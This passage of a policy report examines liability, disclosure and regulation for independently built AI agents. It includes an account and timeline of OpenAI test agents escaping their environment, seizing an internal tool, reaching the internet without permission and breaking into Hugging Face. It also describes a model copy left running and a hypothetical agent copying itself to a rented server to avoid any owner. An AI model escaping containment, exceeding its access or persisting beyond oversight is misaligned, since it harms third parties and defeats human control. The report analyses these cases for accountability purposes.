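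Courts also tend to expect people with special knowledge to use it. Bird's job as a head of AI could therefore count against him, even though he was only trying to get into a gym class. The bookkeeper could say that she is an amateur programmer, but keeping clients' papers confidential is part of her profession.

The professional standard would raise another difficulty, because agent building has no settled professional practice. A court could look to published advice such as IMDA's, or to the baseline practices that Shavit and colleagues proposed. Builders can't rely on the defence that everybody leaves the permissions open, because a court would not have to accept common practice as good enough. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, a court found tug owners at fault for not carrying working radios, even though most tugs had none.

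### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The most serious documented incident of 2026 came from a frontier lab. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the events from OpenAI's own disclosures.

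| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm; staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Another alarm showed that agents had taken control of the internal tool that hosted the board |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests after partial repairs |
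| 10–13 July | About 700 agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI confirmed that its own models were involved |
| 29 July | OpenAI found a last copy of a research model still running |

Nguyen and colleagues object to calling these agents "rogue", because the word draws attention away from the managers who let the tests continue. OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in, which supports their view that the harm was foreseeable. The evidence is incomplete, however. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research for an outside review but limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

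The same reasoning applies to MJ Rathbun's operator. Telling the agent "You respond, dont ask me" was a decision about supervision, and so was leaving it running after the attack. But this operator seems to have had no clear warning until after the post was online.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). The group accuses OpenAI of unauthorised access to computers and relies partly on a new California law that rules out blaming the AI's autonomy. It wants court orders rather than money. According to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the group had to show an injury of its own and cited dozens of hours of staff time spent on briefings about the incident. Its founder said it acted because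 Hugging Face had not.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the attorney general calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI says that the law group's suit is meritless and that California is singling it out for a problem every major lab has found.

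Neither case is an ordinary negligence claim by a victim, so neither is likely to settle how much care an independent builder owes.

### Differences in scale and traceability

Each of the independent cases involved a single agent, while the OpenAI incident involved about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had the computing power to run them all, and according to the law group's complaint, it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting risky hacking. A builder who rents a model usually has neither that much computing power nor the ability to remove the provider's filters.

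This explains much of the difference in scale, but it doesn't show that independent builders are more careful. Bird's agent and OpenAI's agents both used a weakness in someone else's system to finish a task. If a builder could run hundreds of capable agents as cheaply as one, the same carelessness could do far more damage. OpenAI's researchers have also warned that attackers will soon use groups of agents to cause harm deliberately.

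OpenAI was also far easier to hold to account than MJ Rathbun's operator, though only once it confirmed, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, that its models were involved. By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had ordered the company to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Nobody could send such an order to MJ Rathbun's operator, who could have deleted the agent's logs at any time.

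How hard a builder is to trace depends mainly on whether the agent's accounts lead back to a person, not on independence alone. Bird's agent was trying to get him a place in a class, so the gym could have worked out whom the cancellation had helped. MJ Rathbun's operator, by contrast, gave the agent its own accounts and never publicly linked them to a real name.

### Agents with no identifiable owner

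Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez then imagines an agent that copies itself to a rented server and pays for it from a cryptocurrency wallet that only the agent controls, which would leave nobody to hold liable. Lopez says that no such agent has been documented, though current technology would allow one.

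MJ Rathbun is a different problem because the public couldn't identify its owner. Shambaugh called the agent untraceable, but a court might have more success. GitHub has records of the account, and any provider that charged for a model probably has payment details. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them. The search would be harder if the operator had used an open-weight model at home, because no model provider would have records.

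Shambaugh wants rules that require agents to be identifiable and traceable to their owners, hold operators liable, and make platforms enforce these requirements. One such proposal is a register of agents. These rules would help most with careless owners who have no particular reason to hide. An attacker could use a stolen identity, and an agent like the one Lopez imagines would have nobody to register it. The company renting out the server could still switch that agent off, and the company would be much easier to find than the person who started the agent.

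### Why incident reports give no rate of harm

These cases don't show how likely an independent builder is to cause harm. Estimating that likelihood would require the number of harmful incidents and the number of builders or agents over the same period. Estimates of the number of builders range from thousands to millions, depending on who counts as a builder, and the number of incidents is at least as uncertain.

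Some victims don't know that an agent has harmed them. Nobody appears to have told the person who lost the place at the gym, and the story became public only because Bird told it. But unusual cases receive a lot of attention. Dozens of news outlets covered one cancelled place on a waiting list within a day, whereas ten thousand agents booking classes without trouble would not have made the news.

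These problems carry over into incident databases. Shambaugh wrote four of the six reports behind *Incident 1373*, the AI Incident Database's entry on MJ Rathbun, and another is the Ars Technica retraction. The entry lists Moltbook as one of the system's alleged developers, though the operator said only that the agent had spent some time there. The OECD's entry on the gym is titled *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026). The title identifies the model but not OpenClaw or the owner, so someone counting incidents by title would blame the model provider for a harm that several parties could have prevented.

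Comparing counts for labs and independent builders would also be misleading. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), the attorney general called the attack one of "80 known incidents". Labs have monitoring systems, and outsiders press them to publish what they find, while a hobbyist may keep no log. A safer lab could therefore report more incidents than a group of careless amateurs. A fairer comparison would follow a random sample of agents from each group for several months, using the same logging and definition of harm.

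## Disclosure and expert review of independently built agents

Nobody knows how often independently built agents cause harm, partly because their builders seldom have to tell anyone what the agents can do or what has gone wrong. Disclosure would supply some of that information, and expert reviewers would check whether it is true.

The bookkeeper could disclose her assistant's design, meaning its tools, permissions and safeguards. She could also disclose a flaw, which *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. Or she could disclose an incident, an event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. For example, a setting that lets the assistant email anyone is a flaw, and it leads to an incident if the assistant sends a client's letter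 to a stranger. She could also tell the people her assistant writes to that it is an AI.

It also matters whom she tells. Her clients need to know where their letters go. An insurer that receives an odd email needs to know that an AI wrote it and how to reach her. The model provider can act on a weakness in the model but can do little about her permissions file. An authority needs reports in a standard form to compare many builders. A post on her blog could in theory reach all of them, but her clients are unlikely to read it.

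### What one page would contain

The table shows what the bookkeeper might write about her assistant. The details are invented, and most of the headings come from longer templates for commercial agents.

| Heading | The bookkeeper's entry |
|---|---|
| Builder and contact | Her name, and an email address for reporting problems |
| Purpose | Finds renewal dates, compares quotes, drafts emails |
| Model and harness | A rented model, with its version; about 100 lines of her own code, last changed on 3 November |
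| What it can read | Her whole mailbox, including clients' letters; her documents folder; any web page |
| What it can do | Send email, change files, fill in web forms |
| What needs her approval | Sending email and deleting files, but not submitting web forms |
| Where data goes | Every email it reads goes to the model provider; its notes stay unencrypted on her laptop |
| Identification | Each email ends with a line saying that an AI drafted it |
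| Tests | It refused to open a forbidden file; it obeyed one of ten hostile emails |
| Known weaknesses | It could leak data through a web address |
| Incidents | None known; she keeps logs for 90 days |
| How to stop it | Close the program and cancel the model's access key |

Filling this in would take her an hour or two, and she might learn something from it. The row on approvals shows that the assistant could cancel a policy through an insurer's website without asking her, which she may not have noticed while thinking about email.

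However, she can only put on the page what she knows. Only one of the 28 Chinese builders interviewed brought up prompt injection without being asked, so many builders would leave "known weaknesses" blank in good faith. Specific questions would work better, such as whether the agent can write to an address its owner has never used. The page also goes out of date whenever she changes a tool or a permission, or the provider replaces the model.

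### How much established companies disclose

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded 45 kinds of information about each of 30 widely used agents. They relied on public documents and correspondence and did not test the agents. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety entries for the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries, or 56%. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and could document outside testing for only three. A company may have run tests and kept the results to itself, so these figures measure how much companies publish rather than how careful they are.

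Only four agents, all from frontier labs, had safety evaluations of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most of the other developers build on someone else's model, and that model's safety report doesn't cover the tools or permissions they add. For the same reason, the bookkeeper can't cite her provider's report as evidence that her assistant is safe.

The researchers also found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Six presented themselves to websites as ordinary browsers. ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, digitally signs each web request so that a site can check where it came from. But people who know they are dealing with an AI may still not know who operates it. Shambaugh knew that MJ Rathbun was an AI agent but had no way to contact its operator.

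Hardly any independent builder's agent could qualify for the index. An agent had to be publicly available, usable without programming knowledge and suited to general work. It also needed at least 10,000 searches, at least 20,000 GitHub stars, or a developer that was either worth at least $1 billion or on one of several lists of prominent AI companies. These criteria make sense for finding the most influential agents, but Staufer and colleagues warn that smaller ones may follow different patterns.

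Limited evidence suggests that some small groups disclose more. The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), compiled at the end of 2024, covered 67 systems, including 18 from universities. Sixteen of those 18 had released their code, compared with about half of all the systems. However, academics get credit for publishing, so hobbyists may behave differently. The edition's safety findings were no more encouraging, as developers had reported outside safety evaluations for fewer than 10% of the systems.

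Established companies therefore set a low standard. A builder who left more than half of the safety questions blank would look normal beside them. The bookkeeper, who reports on her page that one hostile email in ten succeeded, discloses more about testing than most companies do. She would have good reason to complain if a government made her fill in the page while companies a thousand times larger could leave theirs empty.

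### How people report a flaw privately

Publishing a flaw immediately alerts attackers as well as owners. Security researchers therefore developed coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the maintainer agree to keep the flaw secret until a fix exists. Suppose the bookkeeper publishes her code, 300 other bookkeepers install it, and a student discovers that the assistant obeys instructions hidden in calendar invitations.

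1. The student writes to her privately, describing the flaw and how to reproduce it.
2. She confirms that she has received the report, and they agree on a date for publication, often about 90 days away.
3. She reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is.
4. She writes a fix, tests it and perhaps asks the student to try it.
5. She releases a new version and tells her users to install it.
6. She publishes an advisory that names the affected versions and credits the student. A public identifier, usually a CVE number, lets security software recognise the flaw.

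*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) describes the traditional bargain behind these steps, in which the finder offers insight and confidentiality, and the maintainer responds promptly and gives credit.

The disclosure process can break down even in a well-known project. IBM reports that researchers were disclosing flaws in OpenClaw faster than anyone could assign CVE numbers. A company whose security software tracks flaws by CVE number may miss those without one. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) covers 602 advisories that OpenClaw published by 15 May, but could not recover the change that fixed the flaw for 130 of them. Someone running an altered copy of OpenClaw would presumably have similar trouble finding the fixes to copy.

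### What fails when one unpaid person maintains the project

The third step takes the most time. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that popular projects used to receive two or three reports a week and less popular ones about one a month. Some now receive hundreds at once. Robinson estimated that each report takes two to eight hours of unpaid work.

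OpenClaw, a new project, received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026, by its own count. It published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports labelled critical, 95 were invalid, making this the least reliable label. Some of them described the agent's ability to run commands as a vulnerability, although running commands is its purpose. On Robinson's estimate, reading all 1,309 reports would have taken between 2,600 and 10,500 hours, or full-time work for four to sixteen people over that period. Obviously invalid reports take less time to reject, but a single volunteer still could not have kept up.

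OpenClaw's maintainers responded by writing down what the software is meant to protect and what its owner has to accept. They can then close a report that only describes expected behaviour by citing the document. The bookkeeper could do the same in a paragraph, for example by stating that anyone who can use her laptop can also command the assistant.

Even accurate vulnerability reports can take maintainers a long time to assess. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in February 2026 after a flood of reports about invented ones. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that the newer reports are mostly accurate but still numerous. They often describe an ordinary bug rather than a security flaw, and they rarely include a fix. Assessing each one takes hours to days, whereas the repair is usually quick. *Triaging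 the AI Horde* (2026), published by Adventures in Nodeland, describes a workload of 20 to 40 reports a week, nearly all written by AI and several of them duplicates.

Most independent builders, by contrast, have nobody examining their agents. If the student does find a flaw, there may be no private address for reporting it, and the bookkeeper may be on holiday or have given up the project. Even if she fixes it, her brother's copy will stay vulnerable until she remembers to tell him, and she can't reach people who copied her code without her knowledge.

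A few measures would help without requiring the maintainer to do the work of a security department. She could list a contact address and say when she no longer maintains the code. The hosting site could forward private reports and warn visitors about abandoned projects. A coordinating body such as CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University, can step in when a maintainer doesn't answer. Someone who finds a flaw with AI could also use AI to draft and test a fix, so the maintainer would only have to check it.

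### Reporting an incident

After an incident, a builder should first help the people affected. If the bookkeeper's AI assistant forwards a client's bank details, she should stop it, save the log and tell the client soon enough for him to call his bank. She can wait a day to report the incident to a public database, although the report may help other builders avoid the same mistake.

A hobbyist who finds a flaw in her agent would probably not know where to report it. The cause might lie in the permissions she gave it, in a plug-in or in the model, and each has a different owner. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Some accepted only problems with one company's products, and others only certain kinds of problem. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to were unaware of the existing options, so a hobbyist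 probably would be too.

FLARE-AI, a reporting system, has six required fields and can send one report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases, so the bookkeeper would not have to work out who is responsible. Its designers took advice from 49 experts in 32 organisations, but they have not shown that it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

A builder's main reason for not reporting her own mistake is still that the report gives the injured person evidence against her. Only three of the 12 reporting systems allowed anonymous reports. Anonymity makes follow-up questions harder, but an anonymous report of a near miss, in which nobody was hurt, is much better than none.

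### When disclosure helps attackers

An advisory that helps 300 owners also helps an attacker choose which of them to target first. Publishing only the fix doesn't avoid this, because anyone can compare the new code with the old. In InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn these public clues into working attacks, leaving maintainers less time between disclosure and exploitation.

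Valsorda instead concludes from the same development that keeping a report secret protects users less than it used to if attackers can find the flaw with their own model. Both arguments support quick repairs over long embargoes. They don't justify publishing a flaw before a fix exists, because attackers still need some effort to find it and a detailed public report would spare them that effort.

The danger of publishing an agent's design depends on how much detail is included. A sentence saying that an assistant can read email and fill in forms doesn't teach anyone to build a powerful harness. Publishing the full code of a harness that makes models much better at breaking into computers would be dangerous, because anyone could copy it for free. The builder of such a harness could publicly describe the agent's abilities and safeguards, and show the code only to a reviewer who has agreed to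 keep it private.

Even the bookkeeper's harmless page needs two versions, one for her clients and one for the model provider, because telling everyone that one hostile email in ten succeeds invites more attacks. Her clients should know that the assistant reads their letters and that she has not solved prompt injection, but the exact wording of the successful email belongs in a private report to the provider.

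### Four kinds of expert review

A disclosure records what the builder believes about her agent. Several kinds of outside help could correct her.

| Form | Who would probably pay | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | The builder, a large customer or a sponsor | Faults in the finished agent, including bad combinations of model, tools and permissions |
| Marketplace screening | The marketplace | Malicious plug-ins, before people install them |
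| Autonomy certificate | Unsettled, but most likely the builder | An agent that does more alone than its builder says |
| Mentoring | Companies and charities | Gaps in what the builder knows and how she works |

**Independent testing** finds real faults, and much of the recent evidence comes from ordinary open-source software. The security company Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs it reported in 70 projects. At the time of the count, the projects had accepted fixes for 466 and were still deciding on fixes for another 213. The other 1,357 had no fix yet, and some may have been false alarms, because the company also counts reports closed at the first assessment. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which thousands of raw AI findings yielded 99 checked reports for six projects. AI reduces the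 work of finding bugs, but people still have to check the results and repair the software.

A test also needs to match how people use the agent. In the study Agents of Chaos, 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. OpenClaw objects that the researchers had given the agents broad access and switched off the guardrails, so the results did not describe the normal product. This is a fair complaint about the headlines but a less convincing defence of the design, because some owners do switch off guardrails, and a reviewer who tested only the recommended settings would miss what happens to those owners.

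**Marketplace screening** already operates on a large scale. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six automatic scanners on 886 malicious plug-ins and 591 harmless ones. The best scanner used by any marketplace missed 4.9% of the malicious plug-ins and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones. Across a whole marketplace, those error rates would be hard to tolerate.

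ClawHub held 48,682 plug-ins from 17,130 authors in March 2026, according to *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026). If 1% of them (487) were malicious, the scanner would catch about 463 and miss 24. It would also flag almost 8,600 harmless plug-ins, so about 19 of every 20 warnings would be false. The true share of malicious plug-ins may be lower, which would make an even larger share of the warnings false. An earlier study that Yang and colleagues cite confirmed only 157 malicious plug-ins among 98,380.

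People who see many false warnings will learn to ignore them. One scanner on ClawHub advised against installing 45.8% of what it examined. False warnings also harm plug-in authors. In one month, OpenClaw's team dealt with about 460 appeals over plug-ins that the automatic system had wrongly marked as suspicious.

The scanners often raised false alarms because they flagged sensitive actions without checking whether the plug-in's purpose required them. For example, a plug-in for paying invoices has to use a password, while one for summarising spreadsheets does not. Some malicious plug-ins got through because a scanner detected the harmful instruction but rated it as minor. Yang and colleagues reduced these errors by rewriting the instructions for one AI-based scanner, which improved its average score in eight of nine comparisons. Two of the marketplaces they examined had no scanner, including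 SkillsMP, which lists more than four million plug-in files.

Marketplace screening also covers only plug-ins. The bookkeeper's harness never passes through a marketplace, and a plug-in that is harmless on its own can become dangerous in an agent that already has access to her clients' letters.

**Autonomy certificates** exist only as a proposal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that a government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company could issue them. The examiner would let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then gradually add human help until the agent succeeded often enough. The amount of help it needed would indicate its level of autonomy.

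This test could underrate the risk of a poor agent that never asks permission. Such an agent might need a lot of help to succeed, and so receive a low level, even though it acts without supervision. A better safety test would check whether the agent stops before a consequential step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also ties each certificate to a particular model, set of tools and setting, and requires renewal when any of them changes. For the bookkeeper, who might edit her permissions at any time, this would mean either constant renewals or a certificate that no longer describes her assistant.

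Mentoring changes the builder as well as the agent. GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gives each project $10,000, three weeks of security education and computing credits, according to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*. OpenClaw took part in the fourth session with about 50 other projects. The course taught Josh Lehman, one of OpenClaw's maintainers, that agents can do almost anything but "you still have to know what to ask them to do", as he explains in GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*.

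GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) reports security improvements in all 138 projects from the first three sessions, and daily.dev's summary counts 191 new CVE records among the results. These results are encouraging but hard to interpret, because GitHub runs the fund and the projects applied to join. Some would have improved anyway, and there was no comparison group. A safety researcher who spent two afternoons with the bookkeeper might help her as much as a formal test would, but nobody has tried this with many home builders.

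### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose a government wanted an expert to spend one working week, or 40 hours, on each of 10,000 agents.

10,000 agents × 40 hours = 400,000 hours

A full-time reviewer works about 2,000 hours a year, so the job would take 200 people a year. If meetings, training and disputes with builders left only 1,600 hours for reviewing, it would take 250. A second review after each agent's first major change would double the number.

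Forty hours is a modest estimate for one review. If the 20 researchers in Agents of Chaos had worked full time for their two weeks, they would have spent about 270 hours on each agent. They probably worked less than that, but at 270 hours each, 10,000 agents would need more than 1,300 reviewers. AI tools might cut a review to four hours, and then 20 reviewers would be enough. A million agents would still need 2,000 reviewers at four hours each.

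Many of the people qualified to review agents already review software without pay. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey which found that maintainers of large projects now rank burnout as their top concern. A review scheme that hired them away from projects with millions of users to inspect hobbyists' assistants could make everybody less safe.

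### Choosing which agents to review

Since reviewers can't examine everything, they should go where an hour of their time prevents the most harm. A simple estimate of that is

value of an hour = (p × d × n × h) ÷ t

where *p* is the chance that a fault harms people during the year, *d* is the chance that a review finds the fault and the builder fixes it, *n* is the number of people it would affect, *h* is the loss to each of them, and *t* is the length of the review in hours. The next table applies this to three invented cases, with *p* at 5% and *d* at 50% throughout.

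| | People affected | Loss to each | Hours of review | Harm prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that sorts its owner's photographs | 1 | $100 | 40 | $0.06 |
| The bookkeeper's assistant | 40 clients | $500 | 40 | $12.50 |
| A template used in 5,000 such assistants | 200,000 clients | $500 | 400 | $6,250 |

At $100 an hour, a full review of the bookkeeper's assistant would cost $4,000 and prevent an expected loss of $500. She would need about 320 clients for the review to break even. Reviewing the template would take ten times as long, but it would prevent an expected loss many times greater than the cost of the review.

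Nobody knows the values of *p* and *d*, but the ranking doesn't depend much on them. The bookkeeper's assistant would deserve review first only if the template were 500 times less likely to cause harm. The number of people affected has the largest effect on the ranking and is also the easiest quantity to estimate.

This suggests that reviewers should begin with whatever many agents share, such as frameworks, templates, default settings and the most popular plug-ins. They should then review individual agents that can do serious and irreversible harm to many strangers without a person's approval, for example by moving other people's money. Other agents would get the one-page disclosure and an automatic test with hostile emails. An agent that cannot reach other people or their data would need neither. Reviewers should look again when an agent gains a new tool or loses an approval step, rather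 than on a yearly schedule.

Builders with good reputations should not be exempt from disclosure and expert review, because reputation can be faked. OpenClaw's maintainers found people copying other contributors' work to collect the badges that marked trusted members.

The rule also depends on what builders write about their own agents, and some will be mistaken or lie. Reviewers could spend about a tenth of their hours on agents chosen at random, including ones whose pages look harmless. These random reviews would mostly catch careless builders, because attackers will rarely submit their agents for inspection. They would also provide an estimate of *p*, how often ordinary agents have serious faults, which incident reports cannot provide.

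## Which laws reach independent builders now

None of the main AI laws has a category for independent builders. People take on legal duties when they train a large model, place a product on the market, work in a regulated sector, handle personal data or cause damage. A hobbyist may therefore fall outside every AI law and still break an older data protection law.

Three builders show how this works. The bookkeeper runs her assistant for her own use, on a mailbox that also holds clients' letters. A retired engineer publishes free code for an agent that answers messages for sports clubs. The two friends who formed a company sell subscriptions to an agent that watches customers' bank accounts, moves spare money into savings and arranges cheaper loans.

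### Training a large model

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for anyone who supplies a general-purpose model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, these duties apply to models trained with roughly 10²³ arithmetic operations or more. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" and adds duties such as reporting serious incidents.

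None of the three trains a model from scratch, but any of them could fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. Under the guidelines, a person who does this becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and the bookkeeper fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens of old correspondence.

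Original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

Threshold: one third of that = 2.4 × 10²³ operations

Her fine-tuning: 6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

She would need to do 500,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. A harness involves no training, so building one can never cross the threshold. Under this test, Poetiq's work on the grid puzzles would count as zero.

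American laws on frontier models set even higher thresholds. California's, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Training on that scale costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so neither law covers any of the three builders.

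The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is narrower still. Its commitments are voluntary, and nobody has asked the bookkeeper to sign it. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, but a one-person project has no staff to form such a team.

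### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, could apply to smaller builders. According to Reason, an American magazine critical of the bill, it would outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Unlike a threshold based on computing or revenue, a list of traits doesn't automatically exclude small builders, because a harness can give a system abilities that the model lacks on its own.

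The bill would be unlikely to directly affect the bookkeeper's 100-line loop, the sports club agent or the savings agent, because all three are far from superintelligence. People who experiment with self-improving harnesses have more reason to worry. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. A loosely worded ban could cover experiments that one person can run over a weekend, like the one in which Qian and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini write its own harness.

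The ban's direct reach would depend largely on whether the final wording treats the harness as part of the system and the person who assembles it as a developer. The ban could also affect all three builders indirectly, if their model provider had to withdraw a model they use. The current bill is very unlikely to pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, and it will lapse if it doesn't.

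### Placing a product on the European market

The AI Act divides duties for finished AI systems, as opposed to models, between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A deployer uses a system under their own authority. Deployers are much like operators, except that the definition excludes people who use AI for a personal, non-professional activity.

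The bookkeeper is probably a deployer, because she uses her assistant to read clients' letters, which is part of her job. She would not be one if it handled only her own car insurance. Being a deployer changes little in practice, because deployers of ordinary systems have few duties under the Act.

Her position as the assistant's builder is less clear. The personal-use exemption covers people who use AI, but the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. Read literally, that definition could make a hobbyist the provider of an assistant that nobody else runs, though an authority seems unlikely to pursue such a case.

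The Act's exemption for free and open-source software does not cover the engineer's agent. It excludes high-risk systems, prohibited practices and systems with transparency duties under Article 50, which applies to an agent that chats with club members. He has a better argument that he has not put the agent on the market, because that requires supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. According to the Act's preamble, putting software in an open repository does not in itself count as making money from it. This argument would be much weaker if he charged clubs for support. If he doesn't, a club that runs the agent under its own name may become the provider in his place.

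Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*, warned small and medium-sized firms that they needed to be ready for it even though the penalties for high-risk systems were on hold. It contains several duties:

- Providers must design a system that deals directly with people so that they know it is an AI from the first contact, unless this is obvious.
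- Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes.
- Deployers must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The two friends are clearly providers, so their agent has to identify itself when it writes to a lender. One sentence in each message would be enough. Marking text so that software can detect it is much harder, and a small team will mostly depend on its model provider for that. The identification duty could also have changed what commercial developers do, since most of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index had no documented practice of identifying themselves by default.

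The Act's strictest duties for finished systems apply to high-risk uses and include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and a formal assessment before release. They were due to start in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists by purpose and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

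Judging a person's creditworthiness is one of the listed uses. The friends' agent would probably stay outside the list if it only finds loans and fills in forms for customers, but it would become high-risk if the friends began using it to score customers for lenders. The insurance entry covers life and health insurance, so comparing car insurance is not high-risk.

The fine for breaking the transparency duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two. If the friends took in €200,000 a year, their maximum fine would be €6,000.

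A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers the security of software that companies sell. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of the Act's other duties start in December 2027. It would cover the friends if customers download their app, but not the engineer as long as his project stays non-commercial.

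### Offering an agent to the public in China

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese authorities led by the country's internet regulator issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Sources describe the document's status differently. Zhao's *China's new AI rules* presents it as one of three regulatory developments that China introduced in July 2026, part of a move towards more detailed and operational rules. *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, calls it a set of "implementation guidelines".

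The text supports Xinhua's description. The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains no penalties and no date on which any duty begins. Most of the 38 items are instructions to officials and industry to study, explore, encourage or improve something. Under China's law on administrative penalties, only laws, regulations and formal rules can create penalties, and a set of opinions is none of these. The Opinions therefore don't bind builders, though they have guided officials since May.

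The Opinions can still affect builders through other laws. In sensitive sectors and key industries, they have regulators decide where agents may operate and impose filing, testing and product recalls, but in accordance with existing laws and standards. For everyday uses such as entertainment and office work, they rely on self-assessment, reporting, platforms' own rules and industry self-regulation. In the version Sinocism published, with the Chinese text beside another translation, the Opinions state the same principle near the start. They call for governance that fits existing policy and relies on the industry's self-discipline.

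The Opinions do not explicitly include or exempt individuals. They mention "developers" in a plan to explore platforms for registering agents, which would hold information about who made each agent, and in a voluntary scheme for rating trustworthiness. Individuals could presumably take part in both, but neither currently imposes a duty.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI do cover individuals. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and they define a provider as an organisation or an individual. A student who opens a chatbot to the public can have legal duties, such as handling complaints and keeping out illegal content. The bookkeeper would have no duties under these measures if she kept her assistant to herself. The engineer would probably have none for publishing code, but he would have some if he ran the agent for clubs as a public service. The two friends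 would be providers, and financial regulators would also take an interest in their product.

The document written specifically about agents imposes no duties, and the binding rules date from before most of these agents existed. This helps explain why the Chinese builders whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed found the law too vague to act on. That may change, because the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster progress on AI laws, according to *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, an analysis of the Opinions.

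### Working in a regulated sector

The friends have the most to do under financial law, because they often need permission before they start. In Britain, anyone who carries on a regulated financial activity as a business, even a small company, needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or an exemption. Operating without either is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

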